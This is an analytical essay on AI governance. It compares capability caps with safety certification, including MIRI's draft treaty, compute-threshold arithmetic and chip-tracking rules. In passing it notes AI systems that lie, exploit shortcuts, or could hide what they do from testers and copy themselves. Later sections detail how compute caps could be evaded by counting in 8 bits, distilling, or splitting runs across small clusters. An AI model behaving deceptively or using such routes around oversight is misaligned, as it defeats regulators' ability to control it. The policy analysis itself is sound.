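# Capping AI Capability Instead of Certifying AI Safety

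## The objection that there was no safety standard to enforce

A cap on artificial intelligence (AI) forbids anyone to develop AI past a stated level of computing power or capability, whatever precautions they take. Most safety regulation works differently. Under certification, an authority allows a product onto the market only after its maker shows that it meets a safety standard. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have drafted caps since 2023, including a treaty on computing power that year and the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Some supporters claim that a cap has an advantage over certification because it needs only a stated limit, not a definition of safe behaviour.

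The no-standard objection is that AI regulation has nothing to enforce, because nobody can specify and test for what makes an advanced AI system safe. Before 2023, a government could have ordered companies to build safe AI, but no researcher could have told its inspectors what to test for.

### How certification works

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, the manufacturer has to show an aviation authority that the design meets written requirements, many of them numerical. Under US and European rules, the structure has to bear one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service, and a full cabin has to empty within 90 seconds through no more than half of the exits. Engineers test the structure by bending a wing in a rig, and they test evacuation by timing volunteers as they leave in the dark. If the aircraft fails, the authority withholds the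 certificate.

Certification needs a standard, a test and an authority that can refuse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has cited this as a model for AI. At a United Nations meeting in 2024, recorded in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he pointed out that aircraft need airworthiness certificates and medicines need extensive clinical trials before anyone may sell them.

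*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes four methods of regulation. Certification falls under one of them, licensing or prior approval. A regulator can also prescribe in detail how a firm must work, set a result and let the firm choose how to reach it, or require the firm to assess its own risks and write a plan for managing them. Only requiring a plan lets a regulator begin without a standard of its own, and even then whoever approves the plan needs some ground for rejecting a bad one.

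### What an inspector would have had to test

Russell (2019) stated the objection most clearly in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that a regulation such as "AI systems must be safe and controllable" would "carry no weight". He argued that the terms had no precise meaning yet and that engineers had no widely known method for making a system safe and controllable. An inspector therefore could not decide whether a system complied, and a company that wanted to comply would not have known how.

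Russell's complaint was about the control of AI systems, especially those more capable than the people in charge of them, not about AI regulation in general. In the same pages he noted that rules were emerging on user privacy, racial bias and self-driving cars, and that a new Californian law forbade AI systems to impersonate humans in certain circumstances.

The lack of a safety standard was partly due to the way engineers build AI. They usually give a system an objective and let it find the means, and Russell, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, stressed how difficult it is to specify objectives completely and correctly. *Human Compatible* gives the example of social-media algorithms designed to maximise the chance that a user clicks on the next item. According to Russell, the algorithms learn to do this partly by changing users' preferences, because people with more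 extreme views are easier to predict. An inspector who tested such an algorithm against its specification would have passed it even if it changed users' preferences.

An inspector who doubted a test result also could not resolve the doubt by examining the model's internals, as an aviation authority can by examining a wing. Russell (2023) told the US Senate in written testimony that nobody knows the internal principles on which large language models operate, and that this causes "severe problems for safety and regulation".

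The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks, who was sceptical about the danger, had raised a similar objection. In July 2017 the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI the biggest risk facing civilisation and urged governments to regulate it before it was too late. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported that leading robotics experts, including Brooks, rebuffed him. In an interview reproduced in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), Brooks argued that a regulation either changes something in the world or applies to nothing, in which case it has no purpose. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked. Brooks thought people were reading far too much into systems such as AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind had beaten the world's best Go players. Russell thought the danger was real, but neither he nor Brooks could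 have given an inspector a list of safety requirements to check.

### Whether mathematical proof could serve as the standard

Steve Omohundro did propose a standard, and the reply he got is the most technical version of the objection. He proposed it in a September 2021 online chat between Eliezer Yudkowsky and a group of mostly anonymous guests about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The chat was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation co-founded by Yudkowsky and concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Omohundro wanted to use mathematical proofs as the test. Computers can check proofs with little computation, and he cited a 500-line program that rapidly verifies all 38,000 theorems in the MetaMath library. He argued that researchers could define limits on what an AI system may do and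 write automatic checkers for those limits. They could then build, and eventually mandate, hardware that runs AI software only after verifying a safety proof.

Yudkowsky answered, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" A modern AI system is mostly enormous arrays of numbers that no engineer can read, adjusted by an automatic training process. A mathematician can prove things about those numbers, such as a bound on the rounding error when a chip multiplies them. But the danger doesn't come from rounding error, and Yudkowsky saw no way to get from such theorems to a conclusion about what the system was trying to do in the outside world.

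Omohundro replied with the example of a robot butler whose owner wants a guarantee that it will not leave the premises. Engineers would need a formal description of the robot's location and the boundaries of the premises, which he regarded as a more careful version of what engineers already do. The example works because "leave the premises" can be defined spatially, unlike "harm nobody". Omohundro admitted that he was still unsure how to constrain a system's use of language and did not want to rely, at that stage, on encoding human values. He hoped that society could get most of what it wanted from AI without unconstrained systems. Yudkowsky thought that systems so tightly limited would be too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

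Yudkowsky thought that testing a system's behaviour, as an aviation authority tests a wing, was no better. Testers can safely examine only weak systems, and he expected the good behaviour that developers train into a weak system to break down as the system grows more capable. He also expected a very capable system to hide what it was doing. A failure at the dangerous level could kill everyone, so testers who waited until then would get no second attempt. One anonymous guest disagreed, arguing that warning signs would appear in weaker systems first and that nobody could make a complex system useful without correcting its faults at some depth. They disagreed about how training carries over from weak systems to strong ones. Neither offered an experiment, and in 2021 nobody had a very strong system to examine.

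The car industry's emissions scandal, which Clark and Hadfield mention, is a milder precedent. Manufacturers built software that detected when a car was being tested and adjusted its performance to pass. But human engineers designed that deception, and the regulators at least knew which exhaust gases to measure.

Yudkowsky was criticising a research proposal, and regulation came up only because Omohundro used the word "mandate". Reading Yudkowsky's question as an objection to regulation is therefore an inference, but a small one, because a law requiring a safety proof would have to state what the developer must prove.

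### Weaker claims that resemble the objection

Clark and Hadfield make a weaker claim than this objection does. They argue that regulators work too slowly and have too little money and too few technical staff. They compare the US National Science Foundation's entire 2017 spending, about $6 billion, with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development in its 2017 fiscal year. They propose licensing private regulators, which would compete to invent methods of oversight, while governments set the outcomes and test whether each regulator achieves them. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) later call the problem a "technical deficit", meaning that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough.

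All of this assumes that a government can specify the outcome it wants and measure it. It can in the cases Clark and Hadfield discuss, where the outcomes are a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and a maximum likelihood that a malicious user gets access to the software of drones with facial recognition. An accident rate is a good measure when accidents are frequent enough to count and small enough to survive. But people who raised the no-standard objection worried about an accident that might happen only once, which would leave no rate to measure.

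MIRI's own writing contains something that looks more like a standard. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists what a project would need to have a realistic chance of preventing catastrophe. Yudkowsky wrote the list in November 2017, according to the editor's note in a recorded version. *July 2022 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2022) gives its six headings: trustworthy command, research closure, strong operational security, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" and sufficient resources. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.) An inspector could check some of these, such as who is in command and how well the laboratory guards its secrets. But the list describes the organisation, so a project might satisfy every heading and still build a system that its staff could not control.

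Yudkowsky thought safety was a meaningful goal and achievable in principle. His essay *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, set a very low bar for "alignment", counting any method that gave a significant chance of there being any survivors at all. He added that he was not claiming alignment was impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He could therefore name the outcome he wanted, but he had nothing an inspector could observe beforehand to tell whether a particular system would produce it.

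### Why its holders put technical work first

Until 2022, most of the people quoted here thought the standard was missing and concluded that the next step was to find it. Russell imagined a time, a few years on, when research had shown how to build "provably beneficial" systems. It might then be feasible, he wrote, to specify design templates, with proofs that they met the requirements, and to make software conform to them before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet. Regulation had to wait for the research that would supply its content. He kept to that order in his 2023 statement to the Senate, *AI Regulation*, where he said that provably safe AI could become mandatory once it existed. In the meantime he asked for measures that would at least have answered Brooks's question, namely bans on particular behaviours, including a kill switch for systems that break into other computers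 or copy themselves.

MIRI put even more emphasis on research. In July 2022, Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, went through the main research proposals to explain why he thought the hardest part of alignment was being neglected. Bensinger's newsletter reports that Soares wanted far more effort to go into that part.

Yudkowsky had considered policy and expected little from it. A guest in the 2021 chat asked whether his grim outlook came from technical or social difficulties, and he answered that it was technical. He thought that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. The guest replied that this sounded like a very large coordination failure. Yudkowsky conceded that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he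 said that "Earth was never going to go down that route".

When asked about stirring up public fear of AI research, he guessed that it might cause a delay of three months, or perhaps two years, and asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He also feared that officials would use the fear as a reason to build AGI first. But he granted that a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends at once. On this view, no policy could replace a solution to the technical problem, but a delay was worth having if researchers used it to find one.

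Hardly anyone in this circle was asking for a halt. Russell's *Human Compatible* quotes a joke about the debate, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) repeats with approval. In the joke, the sceptics say that a couple of bright people should start on the preliminary work but nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, while the believers insist on the same two things in the opposite order.

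### Terms, and the rule that says "no further"

The vocabulary of proposals made after 2022 varies from draft to draft. The table gives each term one meaning, and all the examples except the last are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | A rule that forbids going past a stated level of some input or capability, whoever the developer is and whatever its safety measures | A law bars every company, the most careful included, from training a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. |
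| Certification | A rule that permits a system only after its developer has shown that it meets a safety standard | An authority keeps a medical chatbot off the market until it passes a fixed test on drug doses. |
| Halt | A stop to development past a cap, either for a time (a pause or moratorium) or for good (a ban) | Governments agree that for five years nobody will train a model larger than the largest in existence. |
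| Training compute (FLOP) | The total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written as a power of ten | Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second perform 10^26 in about 116 days. |
| Input line | A cap on what goes into a system, such as training compute, chips or data-centre power | A treaty limits the number of AI chips that one owner may link together. |
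| Capability line | A cap on what a system can do | A law forbids any system that outperforms human experts in most fields. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI that substantially outperforms humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks; legal drafts define it in differing ways | AlphaGo was not ASI, because it outperformed humans only at Go. |

A cap changes what the inspector has to check. If it limits inputs, the inspector counts chips or operations and does not have to examine how the model behaves, so the law does not need Russell's undefined words "safe and controllable." If it limits capability, the inspector still needs a test, but of what the system can do. Either way, somebody has to decide where to set the limit and needs some reason to think that systems below it are tolerable. This leaves open whether a cap escapes the no-standard objection or whether the person who sets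 the limit still needs a safety standard.

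## The argument for a cap, premise by premise

The argument for a cap accepts the no-standard objection and treats it as a reason for a ban. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can state and test for behaviour that would show an AI system above some level of capability to be safe.
2. Governments can enforce a ban without such a statement if the ban refers to something observable.
3. There is an observable line below which the risk is tolerable.
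4. Crossing that line while premise 1 still holds is worse than stopping.

Therefore governments should forbid anyone to cross the line.

Premise 1 applies the no-standard objection only to very capable systems. This limit is necessary because premise 3 requires someone to judge that weaker systems are tolerable, which nobody could do if all AI were impossible to assess.

MIRI published the clearest statement of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards ASI. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body", and conclude that governments should postpone ASI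 until the critical alignment problems are solved. All four premises appear in the paper, though not as numbered steps.

### Premise 1: nobody could test a very capable system for safety

Scher and colleagues support this premise by arguing, as Russell and Yudkowsky had, that nobody understands a system's internals well enough to explain its choices, and that the worst failures would come when humanity could no longer recover from them. They add that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still get AI systems to produce material that developers try to block, and the systems sometimes lie or exploit unintended shortcuts in their tasks.

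The authors consider it enough that alignment is far from guaranteed to succeed, and do not try to prove that it will fail. Their sentence about regulators is about making a system safe, whereas premise 1 is about testing whether it is safe. A drug trial can show that a medicine works even if no chemist can explain how. So not knowing how to align AI supports premise 1 only if a trial is also impossible, which the authors believe because a failed trial of a very capable system might be irreversible.

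The example of medicines also suggests the objection that other industries manage with partial standards. A commentary in Fortune (2026) agrees that regulators cannot anticipate every task, tool and setting, and calls it "practically impossible" to certify AI by testing for all of them. But it recommends continuously evaluating AI in real use, and compares this with how governments regulate driving and the practice of medicine. Driving tests are worth having even though examiners cannot foresee every journey.

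Supporters of a cap can reply that continuous evaluation finds faults by observing failures, which is no help if the first serious accident kills everyone. A partial test may also give false confidence. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes an employee who worries about a new model's capabilities, and whose manager tells her that her job is to get it past official checks they both know are out of date. The scene is fictional, so it shows only how such a failure might happen.

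The objection is strong for systems whose failures people can survive and correct, and a supporter of a cap can accept it for those systems. MIRI's own draft lets medium-sized training runs go ahead once inspectors approve them.

### Premise 2: a ban can refer to something observable

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 100 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterward. Rules usually take more work to write but less to interpret and apply. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

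This legal meaning of "standard" is almost the opposite of the one in "safety standard". The strength requirement for an aircraft wing is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because engineers know the number before they build. Russell's example of an empty regulation, "AI systems must be safe and controllable", is a standard, because a court would have to decide its meaning afterwards. That works poorly if the harm might be so severe that no court survives. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* raises this problem with bans that cover whatever might lead to human extinction. It recommends "crisp thresholds" for what comes before the harm, and argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors.

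Scher and colleagues also favour numerical limits, because these prevent disputes over what words mean. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT.

A bomb within that limit is not safe in any ordinary sense. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017), 150 kilotons is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The most powerful American test, in 1954, was a hundred times the limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the purpose of the limit was to keep both countries from testing new warheads of a megaton or more, because the power of reliable, tested warheads affected each side's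 ability to strike first. The two governments could agree on this without agreeing on what would make a bomb safe. They also did not need to agree on what an explosion was for, because a parallel treaty applied the same limit to each peaceful nuclear explosion, according to the White House's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976).

But people can still disagree about something observable. Each country estimated the other's yields mainly from seismic signals, which vary with the rock's density and water content, and neither could predict the exact yield of its own tests. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, still accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. Both countries had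 promised in 1976 to observe it, but the treaty came into force only in December 1990, after they had negotiated better verification, including a right to inspect the site of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons.

The history still supports premise 2. Even hostile governments could narrow a disagreement about the size of an explosion with better instruments and access to test sites, but no instrument could have settled whether a bomb was safe.

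The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. First, kilotons measure the destructive power that the negotiators wanted to limit, whereas the number of operations in a training run is only a proxy for what the resulting system can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability itself, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Second, a test slightly over the limit did little extra harm, whereas Scher and colleagues insist that nobody can be allowed to build ASI even once. A cap on AI therefore needs to be well below the dangerous level, and an inspector cannot tell from counting operations whether it is low enough.

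### Premise 3: the risk below the line is tolerable

MIRI's draft supports the claim that inspectors can enforce a cap without a definition of safety. An inspector who finds an unauthorised training run above 10^24 FLOP has found a violation, whatever the system does. The draft does not support the separate claim that nobody needs a definition of safety to choose the cap, grant exemptions from it or lift it. Other decisions under the draft involve judgements about safety, as a comparison with the test-ban treaty shows.

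| Decision | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the limit | Measure the yield of the explosion | Count the operations in the training run and check for authorisation |
| Choosing the limit | Decide how powerful a warhead either side may test | Estimate how large a training run can be before it produces a dangerous system |
| Granting exemptions | None for peaceful explosions, which have the same limit under a parallel treaty | The head of the coalition's technical body decides which activities are safe, and the United States or China can veto the decision |
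| Ending the limit | Either government can decline to renew the treaty at the end of a five-year term | Governments judge that they can develop ASI safely |

The technical body can also pause a permitted training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, and the run stays paused until the body deems it safe to proceed. At all these points officials would need grounds for calling an AI system safe, and according to the no-standard objection they have none. The 2026 US bill has the same feature. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

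Choosing where to set a cap requires less than certifying a very capable system. To certify a system that could do enormous harm, an authority must be confident that it will behave well, whereas to set a cap it only needs to be confident that systems below the cap are too weak to do that harm, however they behave. MIRI's draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. By that test, a chatbot that lies to its users would be tolerable if it could not do this.

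Evidence that a system is weak is also easier to get, because similar systems are already in use. Scher and colleagues set their limit of 10^24 FLOP slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They report that systems trained with about 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no approval, have so far appeared innocuous. They therefore rely on a track record rather than a definition of safe behaviour, though they still have to judge which abilities are dangerous and how much risk to accept.

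A cap might draw the line in the wrong place. Kaplow discusses how rules in general can cover too much or too little. A speed limit forbids harmless driving on an empty road and allows dangerous driving in fog. A cap on AI could likewise forbid a useful, harmless system or allow a harmful one. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, and they describe many of the numbers in their draft as guesses. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier version that limited unmonitored hardware to about eight Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The published draft sets the limit at 16.

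The policy analyst Dean Ball considers compute thresholds the wrong tool and would regulate companies instead of models, according to a summary of his interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin.

Scher answers the worry about misplacement by arguing that uncertainty is a reason to stop early. "We also don't know where the line is", he says of the point at which AI becomes dangerous, and compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the sensible response is to brake. A driver who can't see the edge still knows that the road behind is solid, and a cap close to systems that people have used for some time relies on the same kind of knowledge. The reply weakens as the cap moves further above those systems, or as better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power.

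Scher and colleagues give another reason for stopping before the danger is visible. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which would be more invasive. But a cap set deliberately low will forbid some harmless systems. Whether that is justified depends on premise 4.

### Why premise 1 alone does not lead to a cap

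People who accept that nobody can test a very capable system for safety have drawn at least three conclusions. Before 2023, Russell and MIRI mostly concluded that researchers should solve the technical problem first. Others conclude that governments should have the missing standards written and let development continue as companies meet them. More recently, MIRI has concluded that development should stop. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents a global halt as a way for humanity to develop its scientific understanding of AI before building very capable systems. This is close to the older position in that research still comes first, but development now has to wait for it.

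Opponents of regulation use the same ignorance to argue for leaving AI alone. A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason asks why anyone would expect politicians to find the way forward when the best technologists are struggling to. The blog post *How should AI be regulated?* reports a similar view, that regulation is costly and slows technology, so it may be best to have none while nobody knows what they are regulating.

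These positions differ mainly over what should happen while the ignorance lasts. The law settles such questions with the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If premise 1 is true, the evidence about a very capable system will always be inconclusive, so whoever has the burden always loses. Development continues if a government must first prove that the system is dangerous, and stops if the developer must first prove that it is safe.

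Certification places the burden of proof on the developer. The physicist Max Tegmark favours this approach, according to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an unofficial write-up of his debate with Ball. Companies would have to show that their systems will not, for example, escape human control, so the government would not have to list every possible danger. While premise 1 holds, no company could show this for a very capable system, so certification would amount to a halt. But an authority would still have to examine each company's evidence and have grounds for rejecting it. Under a cap, a company's evidence about its own system makes no difference unless the authorities grant an exemption or change the cap.

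Under MIRI's draft, the parties also assume that any unauthorised training run that exceeds the limits was meant to create ASI, so inspectors don't have to prove what the developer intended.

The precautionary principle is the usual argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This allows a government to act before it has proof, but does not specify how much it should give up. A stronger version would forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe. Critics object that this version gives no guidance when stopping is also risky. A halt to AI, for example, might delay medicines or give governments new surveillance powers.

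Scher and colleagues do not rely on the stronger version. They write that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but that ASI is an exception because of what it could do. Their case therefore depends on the size of the risk, which a government has to weigh against what would be lost by stopping.

### Premise 4: crossing the line is worse than stopping

Premise 4 can be written as an inequality. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if developers cross the line, q the probability that remains under a halt, L the loss in a catastrophe and C the cost of the halt. Stopping is better if

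(p − q) × L > C.

Scher and colleagues set p at 10 per cent, a figure they attribute to many experts, and take the loss to be human extinction. They call this risk unacceptable and compare it with the risks in industries such as nuclear power, where, they argue, authorities demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

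The figure is much less certain than the comparison suggests. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has such data for ASI. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, but that need not defeat the argument, because with about eight billion people alive, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

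The US bill drew objections about both the benefits and the effect of a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In a reply published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative".

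Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They would keep current AI applications available, so C covers only what more capable systems would have added, though that could still be a great deal. A halt that removed the whole of a 10 per cent risk would save 800 million expected lives. About 60 million people die each year, so if ASI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a far more generous assumption than ITIF makes, a delay of about 13 years would lose as many lives as the halt saved. If ASI would prevent one death in ten, the delay would have to last about 130 years to lose that many.

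MIRI thinks the halt might last for decades. Under very optimistic assumptions about the benefits of AI, a 10 per cent risk to people now alive would not justify so long a halt. Its supporters would have to argue that the risk is higher, or also count the future generations that extinction would prevent.

ITIF also wants safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of more capable AI. If that works, premise 1 may stop being true without a halt, and some AI companies hope to speed this up by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be unable to solve the problems quickly, or may be too untrustworthy to rely on. More capable systems would be more likely to succeed but also more dangerous to build. This is a reason to doubt the companies' plan, but a halt would also leave researchers without the help of stronger systems.

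The objection about rival countries concerns q. Castro argued that China will not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States does, and that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". If he is right, q is almost as large as p, and an American halt would achieve little even if ASI is as dangerous as MIRI believes.

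MIRI largely agrees with this objection to a halt by one country. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They conclude that a halt must cover every country, with sanctions and stronger measures against those that refuse. The objection is therefore much stronger against a national law than against a treaty. But a treaty needs China's consent, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to one.

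Scher also replies that rivals have less to gain from ASI than from earlier weapons. Nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its opponents, but a misaligned ASI would kill the people of the country that built it along with everyone else. A government that accepts this has no reason to race, but one that expects to solve alignment in time still has a strong reason to. The reply therefore works only if rival governments also accept premise 1.

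## Limits on training compute: how the line is drawn and checked

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, because the size depends mainly on two quantities that the developer chooses. One is how many parameters the model has, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The other is how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model will process. The usual approximation is

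C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction. It takes part in about four more while the training software works out how to improve the prediction. Nothing in the formula depends on how the model behaves, so an inspector can apply an input line to a model that nobody has trained yet.

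Training a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only the roughly 37 billion it uses for any one token count. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. With about 15.6 trillion training tokens, it comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

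The formula is approximate, but a 20% error would not move any of these models across a limit in the drafts below.

### The drafted limits

MIRI's draft treaty prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must give the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which is meant to keep out newly invented algorithms.

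A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. The draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications.

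*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban starting at 10^24 FLOP before MIRI's draft did. It would ban possessing and using models above that limit as well as developing them. As worded, it would have required governments to shut down GPT-4, which, according to MIRI's *Summary*, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whereas MIRI's draft would let people keep using it. Miotti's treaty also sets a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security and third-party audits.

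Miotti leaves most of the checking to later negotiation. Governments would report their own large concentrations of advanced hardware and promise to negotiate in good faith over independent inspections and an international agency. They would also meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). That is a thousand times MIRI's limit and a hundred times the 10^25 line in the US bill of 2026. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP. He also proposes a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, roughly the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. None of the other drafts compared here limits how fast a model may run.

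In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose first phase sets up laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. According to *Keep the Future Human*, the plan would send all frontier AI development through a single international body and rely on outright prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions. Aguirre endorses the plan too, but expects it to need even more political will than his own plan.

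The example models fare very differently under the numerical limits.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs safeguards | Below the reporting level |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Over the limit | Over the limit | Below the reporting level |
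| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over the limit | Over the limit | Within the cap, but the developer must report it |

### What counts as an operation

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and developers now do most training with them. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations but gives no rate for converting other lengths. If inspectors converted by length, four 8-bit operations would count as one 32-bit operation. DeepSeek-V3, whose developers did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8 bits, would then come to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and fall below the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

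The count also depends on whether a model's total includes computation used to train other models. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with little computation. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the small model's total includes the computation used to train the larger model. If the 8-billion-parameter model had learned from text written by Llama 3.1 405B, it would count as about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10^23. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the lower figure would apply. Inspectors would still see the training data and could refuse approval.

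These questions are technical, and a standards body could settle them. None of them requires anybody to decide whether a model is safe.

### Why the line for chips is at 16

A limit on training runs is useless if people can train in secret, so MIRI's draft also limits unmonitored hardware to 16 H100s or other chips with the same total speed. The limit covers chips in one place and chips in different places that work together over a network. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

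Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, move them to declared sites and give the technical body a register of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

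The draft also requires tracking new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

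The figure of 16 comes partly from how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second:

- 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) is about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
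- 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about two years.

With 16-bit numbers, both times double. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could therefore pass the approval threshold in a week or two, but would need years to reach the prohibited level. The paper calls the latter "somewhat impractical".

By the same arithmetic, sixteen chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. A small group could therefore download an existing model and break the limit without owning enough hardware to need monitoring.

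A group could also divide a large run between several small clusters. Without any loss of speed, 24 clusters of 16 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month, with hardware worth about $12 million. In practice they would lose a lot of speed, because chips in different buildings exchange data slowly. The draft forbids both such arrangements and research into training methods that would make them work better.

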